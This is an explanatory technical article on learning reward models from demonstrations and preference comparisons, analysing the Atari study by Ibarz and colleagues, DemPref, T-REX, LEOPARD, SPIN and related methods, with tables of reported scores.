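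Other researchers later tested how much up-to-date rewards matter. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained simulated robots from comparisons and recomputed every stored reward whenever the reward model changed. On a four-legged walking task with 1,400 comparisons, this worked significantly better than keeping the old rewards. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), part of the buffer held poor-quality transitions with an initial reward of zero, and the agent did worse when those zeros were never updated. This is a harsher test, because the zeros were arbitrary to begin with. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) still uses the technique, relabeling the whole buffer for a Q-learning agent whose preferences come from a language model.

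Recomputing the rewards does not immediately correct the Q-values, which come from earlier rewards and need many updates to adjust to a new reward model. Each transition's priority also depends on its TD error when the algorithm last drew it, possibly under an older reward model.

### The training protocol in order

With these parts in place, Ibarz and colleagues train the agent and the reward model as follows:

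1. An expert game tester plays three to nine episodes of the game. The recordings last between 12 and 84 minutes and are the same ones that Hester and colleagues used.
2. The agent trains on the recordings alone for 20,000 batches.
3. The agent plays the game, and a program draws pairs of clips from this initial play.
4. The annotator labels the pairs. In some experiments, a program also adds automatic labels that favour the demonstrations.
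5. The reward model trains on these labels.
6. The agent trains on the recordings again, this time for 60,000 batches, with rewards from the trained reward model.
7. The main training runs for 500 iterations. In each one, the agent plays 100,000 steps and learns as it plays, the annotator labels new pairs of clips, and the reward model trains again on all the labels so far.

The agent needs two rounds of pretraining because the reward model and the agent depend on each other. The reward model needs labelled clips, which have to come from an agent whose behaviour is already worth comparing. The initial 20,000 batches produce that agent. At this stage the reward model is untrained and outputs small random numbers, so the Q-learning losses add only noise, which slightly reduces overfitting. The agent learns almost entirely from the margin loss.

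The Q-learning losses become useful once the reward model has trained on some labels. Over the 60,000 further batches, the agent learns which parts of the recordings lead to reward, so it starts the main training with Q-values that roughly fit both the reward model and the expert's choices.

An agent can also produce useful early clips by exploring. Lee and colleagues point out that demonstrations are hard to obtain, and instead let the agent explore for 10,000 steps with a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. On the four-legged walking task, this sped up learning and improved final performance. Exploration provides varied behaviour to compare, but it doesn't show the agent how to do the task.

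Several settings differ from the original DQfD:

| Setting | Hester and colleagues | Ibarz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of reward | Game score on a log scale | Reward model |
| Steps in the multi-step loss | 10 | 3 |
| Margin | 0.8 | 1 |
| Priority bonus for demonstrations | 1 | 3 |
| Priority exponent $\alpha$ | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Pretraining batches | 750,000 | 20,000 + 60,000 |
| Share of random actions | 1% | 10%, falling to 1% over the first 100,000 steps |

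Ibarz and colleagues cut pretraining to about a ninth, but increased the margin and drew demonstrations more often afterwards. They did not report how much each change mattered. The main training has 12.5 million batches, over 150 times as many as pretraining. Even if only 6 per cent of the draws were demonstrations, the agent would train on about nine times as many expert transitions during the main training as before it. Most of the imitation therefore happens while the agent is also learning from the reward model.

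### The cost of permanent imitation

The margin loss treats the expert's action as the best one, even when it isn't. If the reward model strongly favours another action, the loss still pushes that action's value below the expert's throughout training. Two of the three NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Ibarz and colleagues objected to this. One asked what would happen if the demonstrations were poor but the preferences could lead to a good policy, since the demonstrations would keep pulling the agent in the wrong direction. The other did not see why the buffer should always keep expert transitions that might be suboptimal.

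In the racing game Enduro, demonstrations can hold the agent back. The agent easily beats the expert, and more labels raise its score only when it trains without demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues tried gradually fading out the margin loss during training, which improved the results in Enduro. In games where the demonstrations are critical, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, performance fell as the loss faded. They kept the loss at full strength and listed the experiment among their unsuccessful ideas, without giving scores. A schedule based on the expert's quality might have done better, but judging that quality without the game score would itself require feedback.

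The reviewers' objection covers two separate choices, keeping the recordings in the buffer and applying the margin loss to them. Q-learning can learn from a bad move because the recording shows what followed it, whereas the margin loss trains the agent to repeat the move. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) came close to separating the two. Its Atari agent applied the margin loss only to the expert's best episode, skipped pretraining and filled a fixed quarter of every batch with demonstrations. In tests on six games, removing the margin loss made no significant difference, but removing the demonstrations severely reduced scores in games with sparse rewards. In games that are easy to explore, such as Seaquest, the agent did at least as well without demonstrations.

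That agent had access to the game score, so the recordings showed exactly where the expert earned points. In the 2018 preference study, the reward model has to predict the rewards on the recordings, and it trains on clips of the expert's play only in experiments with automatic labels. The margin loss does not depend on the reward model, which may be why fading out this loss was so harmful in the hardest games.

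Later work on simulated robots found both benefits and drawbacks to keeping the recordings after pretraining. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) pretrained agents on recorded data and then let them practise. On one kitchen task, two of three standard algorithms fell to almost no successes when they lost access to the recordings, and never recovered. But continuing to train on the recordings slowed the agents' learning and limited their final performance. The recordings could be discarded without this collapse if the pretrained agent first collected 5,000 steps of its own play, which helped its Q-values adjust to the new data.

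The same remedy probably would not work in Montezuma's Revenge. It relies on a pretrained agent whose own play is already useful, and Zhou and colleagues' agents learned from a fixed, known reward. Hester and colleagues tested an agent that began with a buffer full of demonstrations and later overwrote them. It did much worse than DQfD on this game.

### When the recordings look different

Learning from demonstrations also requires the recordings to look almost exactly like what the agent sees. Ibarz and colleagues discovered this by accident when the black area over the score was misaligned. A person would hardly notice the difference, but it reduced results to zero in the games that depend most on demonstrations.

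This probably happened because the network learned to tell the two kinds of frame apart. It could then satisfy the margin loss by preferring the expert's actions only in frames where the black area was positioned as in the recordings. The agent never saw such frames while playing, so what it had learned from the expert did not carry over. Its performance would suffer less in games it can explore by itself, because it can learn those from its own frames.

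Ibarz and colleagues tried to make the agent more robust by adding noise and stronger regularisation, which they also use when training the reward model, but every attempt significantly hurt the agent's performance. In Atari they could simply align the black areas. On a real robot, the camera angle or lighting may differ between the demonstration and the agent's own attempts, and these differences are much harder to remove.

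One way to avoid the mismatch is to ask the expert about situations that the agent itself has reached. In *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration*, Chen, Tangkaratt and colleagues (2018) let the agent request an expert action whenever its Q-values were more uncertain than in most of its recent steps, and trained it on the answers with the same margin loss. On four tasks, this agent learned faster than agents that received the same amount of demonstration passively. However, this method requires the expert to be available throughout training.

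## How demonstrations can train the reward model

DQfD uses the demonstrations to train only the agent. The reward model learns from clips of the agent's own play, so in a game that is hard to explore, it may have to predict rewards for screens it has never trained on. In some experiments, Ibarz and colleagues therefore turned the demonstrations into preference labels as well, which required no annotator time. Other methods also learn a reward from demonstrations, and differ mainly in what they assume a demonstration is better than.

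### Automatic labels

The first batch of 500 pairs contains 1,000 clips of the agent's initial play. A program pairs each clip with a random clip from the demonstrations and labels the demonstration clip as better. This adds 1,000 automatic labels to the annotator's 500. The smaller schedules reduce both numbers in proportion, down to 83 labels from the annotator and 167 automatic ones.

The loss treats automatic labels like any others. They make up two thirds of the annotation buffer when the reward model first trains, but the program adds no more later. By the end of a full run, their share has fallen to 13 per cent (1,000 of 7,800).

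The automatic labels rank any 1.7-second clip of expert play above any clip of the agent's early play. Where rewards are sparse, the game score usually doesn't support this ranking. An expert in Montezuma's Revenge spends most of the time walking and climbing between rewards, so in most pairs neither clip contains a reward, and the synthetic annotator would label them equal. The automatic labels can still help because the expert recordings show rooms that the early agent never reaches. The labels raise the predicted reward in those rooms, which encourages the agent to go there before it has scored any points. This is probably why automatic labels improved results in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

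The assumption can also do harm when the expert plays badly. A good Breakout player opens a gap in the wall and lets the ball bounce around behind it, but the recorded expert never did. The automatic labels favoured play without this trick, and they lowered the agent's score.

Another risk is that the reward model can fit the labels by learning any accidental difference between the recordings and the agent's frames, such as the misaligned black area over the score. This can happen because the agent has already imitated the expert for 20,000 batches when it produces its first clips, so in some games they may look much like the expert's.

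Ibarz and colleagues also tried asking the annotator to compare two demonstration clips. This gives the reward model labels on the expert's screens without assuming that the expert is always better, but it did not change performance.

Automatic labels closely resemble generative adversarial imitation learning, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. In that method, a discriminator network learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The discriminator and the agent train in alternation, so the discriminator always compares the expert with the agent's latest behaviour. In theory, training ends when the agent's behaviour matches the expert's, and nothing then trains the agent to improve further. Automatic labels, by contrast, compare the expert only with the agent's first attempts. The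 annotator's later labels can reward behaviour that the expert never showed, so the agent can still surpass the expert.

### Demonstrations as a first estimate of the reward

A demonstration can also narrow down the possible rewards before anyone compares clips. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, developed a method of this kind for robots, called DemPref. It needs much less data than a neural network because it assumes that the reward of a trajectory $\xi$, a full sequence of states and actions, is a weighted sum of features that the designers choose in advance:

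$$R(\xi)=w\cdot\Phi(\xi).$$

For a robot arm that has to reach a target, the features are the gripper's average distance to the target, average height above the table and average distance to an obstacle, so the method only has to learn three weights.

DemPref starts by treating all weight vectors of length 1 or less as equally likely. It assumes that people are more likely to give a demonstration the higher its reward, and updates its belief about the weights accordingly. After $n$ demonstrations the belief is

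$$b_0(w)\propto \exp\Big(\beta_D\sum_{i=1}^{n} w\cdot\Phi(\xi_i)\Big).$$

The parameter $\beta_D$ sets how strongly a demonstration counts as evidence about the feature weights. Suppose a demonstration has a value of 10 on one feature and 0 on another. If $\beta_D$ is 0.02, a weight of 1 on the first feature is 1.2 times as likely as a weight of 1 on the second. If $\beta_D$ is 0.2, it is 7.4 times as likely.

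This simplified formula leaves out the denominator of the full probability, which is a sum over every trajectory the person could have shown and also depends on the weights. Without that sum, the update takes less computation, but the method never compares the demonstration with any alternative.

Next, the robot shows two trajectories, the person picks one, and DemPref multiplies its belief in each weight vector by the probability of that answer under that vector. In simulation, with one demonstration, DemPref reached a given accuracy after 10 questions on each of a driving task, a lunar landing task and the reaching task. Without the demonstration, the same accuracy took 30, 35 and 20 questions. The figures of 30 and 35 exceed the 25-question runs the paper describes, so they are best read as approximate.

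More demonstrations did not always help. On the reaching task, where good demonstrations are hard to give, three demonstrations produced a worse result than one because they concentrated the belief around the wrong reward weights. In a user study, 15 people trained a physical robot arm, once with five demonstrations and inverse reinforcement learning, and once with DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Many had trouble steering the arm. They judged the robot trained with DemPref significantly better at the task, but they did not find the system easier to use, and several complained of waiting about 45 seconds for each new question. The robots trained on demonstrations alone sometimes didn't reach for the target because the learned reward put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle.

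Palan and colleagues also tested a version that keeps the demonstration as a third option in each question. The person ranks all three trajectories, and the best one takes the demonstration's place in the next question. This lets the person reject the demonstration, which automatic labeling always treats as better. The benefit over the standard version was larger when the demonstration was poor. On the driving task with a poor demonstration, this version reached an accuracy after 10 questions that the standard version had not reached after 25. With a good demonstration, the standard version needed about 20 questions.

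### Why collect demonstrations first

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, extended DemPref and changed how it chooses questions. The original DemPref chooses questions whose answers it cannot predict. They prove that a question comparing two identical trajectories is optimal by this standard, because each answer has a probability of one half, even though the answer provides no information.

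This rule scores a question by subtracting the person's uncertainty about the answer from the robot's. If the two trajectories are identical, the robot and the person each have one bit of uncertainty, so the question is worth 0 bits. If the robot can't predict the answer but the person is certain of it, the question is worth 1 bit. In simulation, the robot learned the weights faster with this rule on all four tasks, and people found its questions easier.

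This way of choosing questions also makes the order of feedback matter. A demonstration provides the same information whenever it arrives, but if it arrives first, the robot can use it to choose its questions. Bıyık and colleagues conclude that starting with demonstrations yields at least as much information as starting with questions. This follows directly for a single question. For a series, their proof applies only if the robot asks the best possible series of questions. The robot instead picks each question without planning ahead, which they acknowledge doesn't guarantee the best series, so their experiment is important evidence. Over 100 simulated runs per condition, with one demonstration and 15 questions, accuracy was consistently higher when the demonstration came first, but the differences were small.

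The argument does not apply directly to Atari, because Ibarz and colleagues draw clips at random, so an earlier demonstration cannot improve the choice of questions.

### Ranked and degraded demonstrations

A ranking of demonstrations by quality can supply preference labels. Daniel Brown, Wonjoon Goo and colleagues used such rankings in T-REX, the method they presented in *Extrapolating beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019). T-REX cuts short pieces out of the ranked recordings, pairs them, and labels the piece from the better recording as preferred. It then trains a reward model on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

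Automatic labels only separate the expert from a beginner, whereas a ranking also separates good attempts from mediocre ones. If the reward model learns what makes the good attempts better, it may predict an even higher reward for behaviour better than any of the recordings, and an agent trained on it can surpass the best demonstrator. But T-REX assumes that a ranking of whole recordings also holds for their pieces, so a good player's walk across an empty room counts as better than the moment when a poor player scores.

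D-REX, from *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2020), does not need a person to rank the recordings. It trains an imitator on unranked demonstrations, then has the imitator play with more and more random actions. It assumes that more randomness means worse play, so it ranks games with fewer random actions higher. This requires an imitator that plays clearly better than random. If the imitator already fails at a game, extra random actions change little, and the ranking becomes mostly arbitrary.

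Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) say in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* that using ranked demonstrations gives good results but doesn't teach the reward model that a demonstration is also better than most other behaviour, because the training pairs come only from the demonstrations. An agent may then find other behaviour that the model mistakenly gives a high reward.

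### One formula for many kinds of feedback

Jeon, Milli and Dragan proposed a common treatment of human feedback in *Reward-Rational (Implicit) Choice* (2020). They treat every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, where the person usually but not always picks the option with the highest reward. If each option $c$ in the set $C$ corresponds to one trajectory, the probability of a choice is

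$$P(c)=\frac{e^{\beta R(c)}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{\beta R(c')}}.$$

Here $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. The choice is random when $\beta=0$ and almost always the best option when $\beta$ is large.

With two clips in the set and $\beta=1$, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. If a person switches a robot off, the set contains the trajectory where the robot carries on and the one where it stays still from that moment. For a demonstration, the set contains every trajectory the person could have shown. Since each kind of feedback gives a probability for the same reward function, a method can multiply these probabilities to learn from all the feedback together.

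For demonstrations, the set of options is too large to sum over directly. Even 25 steps of Atari play with 18 actions allow about $2\times10^{31}$ sequences, so algorithms have to approximate the sum in the denominator from samples or restrict the reward to a simple form. The formula also assumes that the person picks one option, which makes it awkward to apply to rankings, several equally good demonstrations, or examples of what not to do.

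Adversarial imitation avoids the huge sum by comparing the expert only with the agent's own behaviour. *Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences* (AILP; Taranovic, Kupcsik and colleagues, 2022) adds preference comparisons to this approach. It trains a single network with one loss that separates the expert's behaviour from the agent's and another that fits the preference labels. This assumes that the demonstrations and preferences express the same goal. The network also keeps learning to tell the expert from the agent's latest behaviour, so the demonstrations continue to train the agent to act like the expert, as in ordinary adversarial imitation.

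### LEOPARD

LEOPARD (Learning Estimated Objectives from Preferences And Ranked Demonstrations), a method by Brown and colleagues, also compares demonstrations with the agent's own trajectories, but it represents all feedback as orderings. A preference label orders two clips. A demonstration ranks above all the agent's trajectories, and a negative demonstration, an example of what to avoid, ranks below them. If someone has ranked the demonstrations, the ordering includes those ranks too.

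For each trajectory $\tau$ that ranks above others, the formula gives the probability of choosing it from a set containing itself and everything below it:

$$P(\tau)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau)}+\sum_{\tau'<\tau}e^{\beta R(\tau')}}.$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the product of these probabilities, plus a penalty on rewards that jump from one step to the next.

Suppose a demonstration has a predicted reward of 2, three agent clips have rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and $\beta$ is 1. The formula gives

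$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^1+e^0+e^0}=\frac{7.39}{12.11}=0.61.$$

Three separate comparisons would have probabilities of 0.73, 0.88 and 0.88, and their product is 0.57. This is close to the 0.61 from LEOPARD's formula, but the two approaches diverge as the agent's clips accumulate. Under LEOPARD's formula, a gradient step raises the demonstration's reward in proportion to one minus its probability, here 0.39, so this factor can never exceed 1. With separate comparisons, the factors add up. Against 1,000 agent clips with a reward of 0, they total 119, compared with 0.99 under LEOPARD's formula. If a method compared a demonstration with each agent clip separately, that one demonstration could therefore easily outweigh the preference labels.

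The order of the demonstrations also matters. A simpler formula would sum the exponentials of all the demonstrations' predicted rewards in the numerator, which only requires some demonstration to beat the agent. Brown and colleagues show that this creates a feedback loop, because the demonstration with the highest predicted reward gets the largest upward push. If two demonstrations have predicted rewards of 2 and 0, the first gets 7.4 times the push of the second, even if the second is better. LEOPARD's formula gives the larger push to a demonstration whose predicted reward is still too low.

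Brown and colleagues prove that if the loss without the smoothness penalty is below $\log 2$, or 0.69, the learned reward matches every ordering in the feedback. In the example above, the loss is 0.49 and the demonstration has the highest reward. But the loss is a sum over all the feedback, and a single label to which the model gives a probability of one half contributes 0.69. With a few thousand labels, some of them wrong, the loss will hardly ever be below the threshold.

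LEOPARD's main assumption is stronger than the one behind automatic labels, because it requires a demonstration to be better than everything the agent does throughout training, not just its first attempts. If the agent overtakes the expert, these rankings become false and the reward model learns to penalise the improvement. Brown and colleagues had the reverse problem in one environment, where the agent easily did as badly as the negative demonstrations. They therefore ranked positive demonstrations above both but did not rank the agent against the negative demonstrations.

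### What the LEOPARD experiments found

The tests used four simulated tasks. Half Cheetah and Ant are robots that learn to run, Lunar Lander is a landing task, and in Cliff Walking the agent crosses a grid without stepping off a cliff. Each condition had 16 random seeds, compared with three runs per condition in the Atari study. Agents trained on the true reward supplied the demonstrations, and a program sampled the preference labels with probabilities that depended on the difference in true reward.

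One baseline used only the loss functions from AILP. The other trained a reward model on the demonstrations by deep inverse reinforcement learning (DeepIRL), then on preferences. Both baselines require choosing how long to train the reward model in each round, so the table shows their best result on each task. In the "both" rows, preference labels replace half of the demonstrations used in the "demonstrations only" rows. The numbers are average true reward and standard error.

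| Method and feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD, both | 5,650 ± 386 | 670 ± 116 | −140 ± 50 | 2,630 ± 322 |
| LEOPARD, demonstrations only | 5,020 ± 555 | 580 ± 199 | −34 ± 26 | 3,000 ± 390 |
| AILP, both | 25 ± 226 | −172 ± 74 | −684 ± 32 | 150 ± 131 |
| AILP, demonstrations only | −45 ± 236 | 554 ± 146 | −100 ± 5 | 555 ± 37 |
| DeepIRL, then preferences | 1,540 ± 374 | 1 ± 163 | −1,720 ± 548 | −766 ± 216 |
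| DeepIRL, demonstrations only | 1,790 ± 162 | 849 ± 102 | −159 ± 18 | 1,780 ± 399 |

With both kinds of feedback, LEOPARD clearly outperformed both baselines on every task. Part of its advantage may come from the ranking of the demonstrations, which neither baseline could use. With demonstrations only, DeepIRL had the higher average on Cliff Walking, but the gap of 269 points is about 1.2 times the combined standard error, so it could be due to chance. The Cliff Walking results leave out runs with extremely low scores. This removed 7 of the 16 runs behind the figure in the table for DeepIRL followed by preferences, compared with 2 for LEOPARD with both kinds of feedback.

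Brown and colleagues then varied the mix of feedback while holding the overall amount roughly constant, and no mix was best on every task. Positive demonstrations alone did best on Lunar Lander and Ant, and preferences with positive demonstrations did best on Half Cheetah, though only by about one standard error. On Cliff Walking, they write that the mixture of all three types did best, but in their table it scored 514, while positive and negative demonstrations without preferences scored 883. Preferences alone scored −252, probably because most short clips of that task show little that matters.

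Preferences combined with positive demonstrations never ranked below third among the five mixes, so they are a reasonable default. Negative demonstrations were riskier. Replacing some of the positive demonstrations with negative ones cut the score on Ant from 3,000 to 754. All the positive demonstrations were good, so the experiments do not show how LEOPARD performs with a weak expert like the one in Breakout.

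### Can preferences erase what demonstrations taught?

Brown and colleagues criticise the common practice of training on demonstrations first and preferences second. They warn that information found only in the demonstrations "might be forgotten or never used", especially if the reward model is strongly regularised or the agent explores too little. A network trained on one dataset and then another can lose what it learned from the first, because nothing in the second loss preserves it.

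They did not test this claim separately, but their results allow a rough check. DeepIRL did much worse on three of the four tasks when it trained on preferences after demonstrations, for example falling from 1,780 to −766 on Ant. Forgetting could cause this decline, but these runs also had only half the demonstrations. AILP also did worse on the same three tasks, though its losses were smaller on Lunar Lander and Ant and nearly as large on Cliff Walking. Forgetting can't explain AILP's decline because AILP trains on both kinds of feedback at the same time, so at least some of DeepIRL's decline may have another cause, such as fewer demonstrations or poor use of the preferences. A direct test would measure the reward model's accuracy on the demonstrations before and after it trains on preferences.

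The criticism doesn't fit some of the methods it covers very well. Brown and colleagues count both DemPref and the 2018 Atari study among the methods that train in sequence. In DemPref, the belief after any number of answers is the product of the initial belief and the probabilities of those answers. Comparisons can outweigh a demonstration but can't erase it, and the order of the demonstrations and answers doesn't affect the final belief.

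In the Atari study, the demonstrations stay in the replay buffer and the automatic labels stay in the annotation buffer, so the agent keeps training on the demonstrations and the reward model keeps training on the labels. The automatic labels become a smaller share of the annotations over time, which weakens their influence but doesn't remove it. In the experiments without automatic labels, the reward model wasn't trained on demonstrations, so it couldn't forget them.

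The closest evidence from Atari concerns the agent rather than the reward model. The agent did worse in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye as the margin loss faded out. This supports the general worry about training in stages and suggests keeping the loss on the demonstrations active throughout.

### Language models

Developers of language models usually train the model first to imitate demonstrations, which are answers written by people, and then improve it with comparisons of its own answers. The reward model, if there is one, typically learns only from the comparisons, as in the Atari experiments without automatic labels. During the second stage, developers often penalize the model for moving too far from its first-stage version, which limits forgetting. Brown and colleagues suggest that LEOPARD could also train language models, but they have not tested this.

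Some methods already treat a demonstration as preferred to the model's own output. Chen, Deng and colleagues introduced one called SPIN in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024). For each prompt, the current model $p_t$ writes an answer $y'$, and the method labels the human answer $y$ as better. It then trains a new model $p$ on these pairs without a separate reward model. An answer's reward is how much more likely the new model makes it than the old one did, on a logarithmic scale, so the difference between the two rewards is

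$$\Delta=\lambda\left(\log\frac{p(y)}{p_t(y)}-\log\frac{p(y')}{p_t(y')}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive constant. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$, the same as for a preference label. At the start the two models are identical, so $\Delta$ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. With $\lambda=1$, if the new model makes the human answer twice as likely and its predecessor's answer half as likely, the loss falls to 0.22. The new model then writes the next set of answers, and the process repeats.

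This method is much closer to adversarial imitation than to the automatic labels on Atari, because it always compares human answers with the latest model's. It also has the same limit as adversarial imitation. Once the model's answers match the human ones in distribution, the labels add no further information, and any model answer that was already better than the human one has been wrongly labeled as worse.

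DITTO, which Shaikh, Lam and colleagues introduced in *Show, Don't Tell* (2024), adapts a language model to one person's style or task from a handful of demonstrations. It ranks each demonstration above the model's answers, and answers from later versions of the model above answers from earlier ones. Like D-REX, it gets part of its ranking from how the examples were produced, without asking anyone to judge them. The rankings between versions are correct only if the model improves from one version to the next.

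## What the combination achieved on nine games

To separate the effects of the two kinds of feedback, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents in four setups:

- imitation of the demonstrations only
- preference labels only, with the same Q-learning algorithm but no recordings
- demonstrations and preference labels
- demonstrations, preference labels and automatic labels

The researchers ran each of the three setups with preference labels under all four labelling schedules, which ranged from 1,133 to 6,800 labels. They trained each agent for 50 million steps, with three runs per condition in each game. The 324 runs used more than a million synthetic labels, which people would have needed about 1,400 hours to provide. With only three runs per condition, small differences may be due to chance.

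The table compares average scores. The "imitation only" and "true reward" columns come from Hester and colleagues, who used the same recordings. They report scores from the best stretch of 3 million steps, which are probably somewhat higher than averages taken at the end of training.

| Game | Expert | Imitation only | Full schedule with demonstrations and automatic labels | DQfD on the true reward |
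|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 366 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 4 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 135 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 5,903 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 576 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | −20 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 43,048 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,134 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 196 | 500 | 12,400 |

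The agent with the learned reward scored higher than DQfD on the true reward in Pong and Private Eye. In Beamrider, Enduro, Montezuma's Revenge and Q\*bert it reached between 62 and 79 per cent of DQfD's score. It fell much further behind in Hero and Breakout, and reached only 4 per cent in Seaquest.

### What preferences added to imitation

The agent trained by imitation alone did badly in most of these games and lost nearly every point in Pong. With the full schedule and automatic labels, the agent trained with both methods scored about 11 times as much as the imitation agent in Beamrider, six times as much in Hero and five times as much in Montezuma's Revenge.

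Ibarz and colleagues give different counts of the games in which their method beat imitation. In the abstract, they claim seven. In the results, they say that demonstrations and preferences together beat imitation in every game except Private Eye, which makes eight, and that six of the nine games show a win in every condition. In the discussion, they again give seven, this time specifying "about 1000 comparisons".

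These counts are compatible if they refer to different amounts of feedback. The agent probably beats imitation in eight games when it has enough labels, seven with the smallest schedule, and six under every variation the researchers tried. With the full schedule and automatic labels, it beats imitation in all nine, because its Private Eye score of 52,000 is also above the imitation score. The abstract's figure of seven is therefore cautious.

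Private Eye is the only game in which adding preference labels to demonstrations made the agent much worse than imitation alone. Imitation does unusually well in this game, and even DQfD with the true reward didn't improve on it. The labels also contain little information, because most of them are ties.

Normalising the reward model may have made this worse, because it always scales the predicted rewards to the same standard deviation, even if the model has learned almost nothing and its predictions are mostly noise. The Q-learning losses would then pull the agent away from the expert's route. Automatic labels train the reward model to predict higher rewards for the expert's screens, so the learned reward and the imitation loss both push the agent towards the expert's route.

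### What demonstrations added to preferences

Demonstrations helped greatly in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent made no progress from preferences alone. In Hero, extra labels didn't help an agent without demonstrations. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and the smallest label schedule did better than one with the full label schedule and no demonstrations.

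These four games also benefited most from extra labels once the agent had demonstrations. The demonstrations make labels more useful by taking the agent to parts of the game where there is something to compare, so the two kinds of feedback are not simply substitutes.

Scores improved significantly with only 20 per cent of the expert recordings, typically a single episode. This was about two and a half minutes of play in Private Eye and four minutes in Montezuma's Revenge. Agents given half of the recordings scored about as well as agents given all of them.

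Hester and colleagues' results with the true reward help to explain why demonstrations matter in each game. Without demonstrations, their Q-learning agent scored 0.1 in Montezuma's Revenge and 154 in Private Eye, so exploration is the obstacle in those games even when the agent receives the true reward. In Q\*bert, the same agent scored 20,694 without demonstrations, and DQfD scored 21,793 with them. Since demonstrations hardly mattered there when the reward was fully available, in the preference study they probably made up for the agent's limited information about the reward.

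Demonstrations made no significant difference in Beamrider, Breakout and Pong, and they were harmful in Enduro. In Enduro, the agent scored about 1,600 with the full schedule and no demonstrations, compared with 1,200 when it also had demonstrations and automatic labels. The weak expert, who never scored above 803, limited its score. The harm doesn't depend on learning the reward from preferences, because Hester and colleagues' agent also scored higher without demonstrations (2,200 against 1,930).

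The agent failed at Seaquest in every setup. It scored about 1,000 without demonstrations and 500 with demonstrations and automatic labels, while the expert averaged 74,374. The agent never learned to surface for air, because the penalty for ending the game was too small.

Preference labels caused a further problem in this game because they record only which clip is better, not by how much. Collecting all the divers and bringing them to the surface earns far more than shooting an enemy, but the agent could learn that both are good without learning how much more the rescue earns. The expert's recordings show the submarine surfacing, but the learned reward gave the agent little reason to imitate that part. When the agent trained on the true reward instead, demonstrations raised the score from 1,863 to 12,362.

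### What automatic labels added

Automatic labels improved scores in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and, most importantly, Private Eye, where the combination lost to imitation without them.

In most other games the demonstrations made no significant difference, but they lowered the score in Breakout, where the expert never tunnelled behind the wall. The agent averaged 85 with demonstrations and automatic labels, compared with about 100 when it learned from preferences alone. Chance could explain part of the gap, since Breakout scores vary widely depending on whether the agent discovers tunnelling in a given run.

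### Superhuman by which standard?

Ibarz and colleagues claim superhuman performance in Pong and Enduro. They don't define the term, but elsewhere they say the agent surpassed the demonstrator in two games. In Pong, the demonstrator's score was easy to surpass. A game ends when one side has 21 points, so the demonstrator's average of −8 corresponds to losing 21 to 13, while the agent's 19 corresponds to winning 21 to 2.

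Researchers usually compare Atari agents with average human scores, which *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) lists for 57 games. The human average in Pong is 14.6, almost 23 points higher than the score of the expert in the recordings. The agent also beats that average, and its 1,200 in Enduro is above the human average of 861.

By this standard the agent also beats the average human in Breakout (85 to 31), Hero (35,000 to 30,826) and, narrowly, Q\*bert (14,000 to 13,455), which brings the total to five games. However, the expert in the recordings scored far higher than the agent in Hero and Q\*bert. The agent beats the expert's average only in Pong, Enduro and Breakout. Its average in Breakout is slightly above the expert's best game, 79. Ibarz and colleagues may have left Breakout out because its scores vary so much between runs.

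None of these standards measures the limit of human play. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledge that the average scores may underestimate it. The human record in Hero, for example, is 1,000,000, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023).

Even a perfect copy of this expert would not reach the superhuman scores, so the agent must have learned from the preference labels how to outperform the expert.

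### Do demonstrations halve the human time?

Ibarz and colleagues say that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. At 750 labels an hour, the full labeling schedule takes 9.1 hours, and the demonstrations add between 12 minutes in Breakout and 84 minutes in Q\*bert.

Half the labels and all the recordings take a total of 4.7 hours in Breakout and 5.9 in Q\*bert, which is 52 and 65 per cent of the time for the full schedule without demonstrations. Demonstrations therefore save about half the time in Breakout and about a third in Q\*bert, if the agent does as well with half the labels.

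The main evidence for combining demonstrations with preference labels is a comparison across nine games. The researchers rescaled each game's scores so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result from any setup scores 1. With demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 preference labels, the agent's lowest score across the games was higher than its median score with 6,800 preference labels and no demonstrations.

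This comparison is impressive, but it doesn't measure the time needed to reach the same score in the same game. The scale also hides shared failures, since the best setup in Seaquest, for example, gets a 1 even if all of them do badly.

The individual games differ too much for one factor to describe them:

- **Q\*bert:** Demonstrations and the smallest schedule take 2.9 hours together and beat 9.1 hours of labelling alone, so the saving is at least two thirds.
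- **Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye:** Agents made no progress without demonstrations under any schedule, so there is no equal performance to compare.
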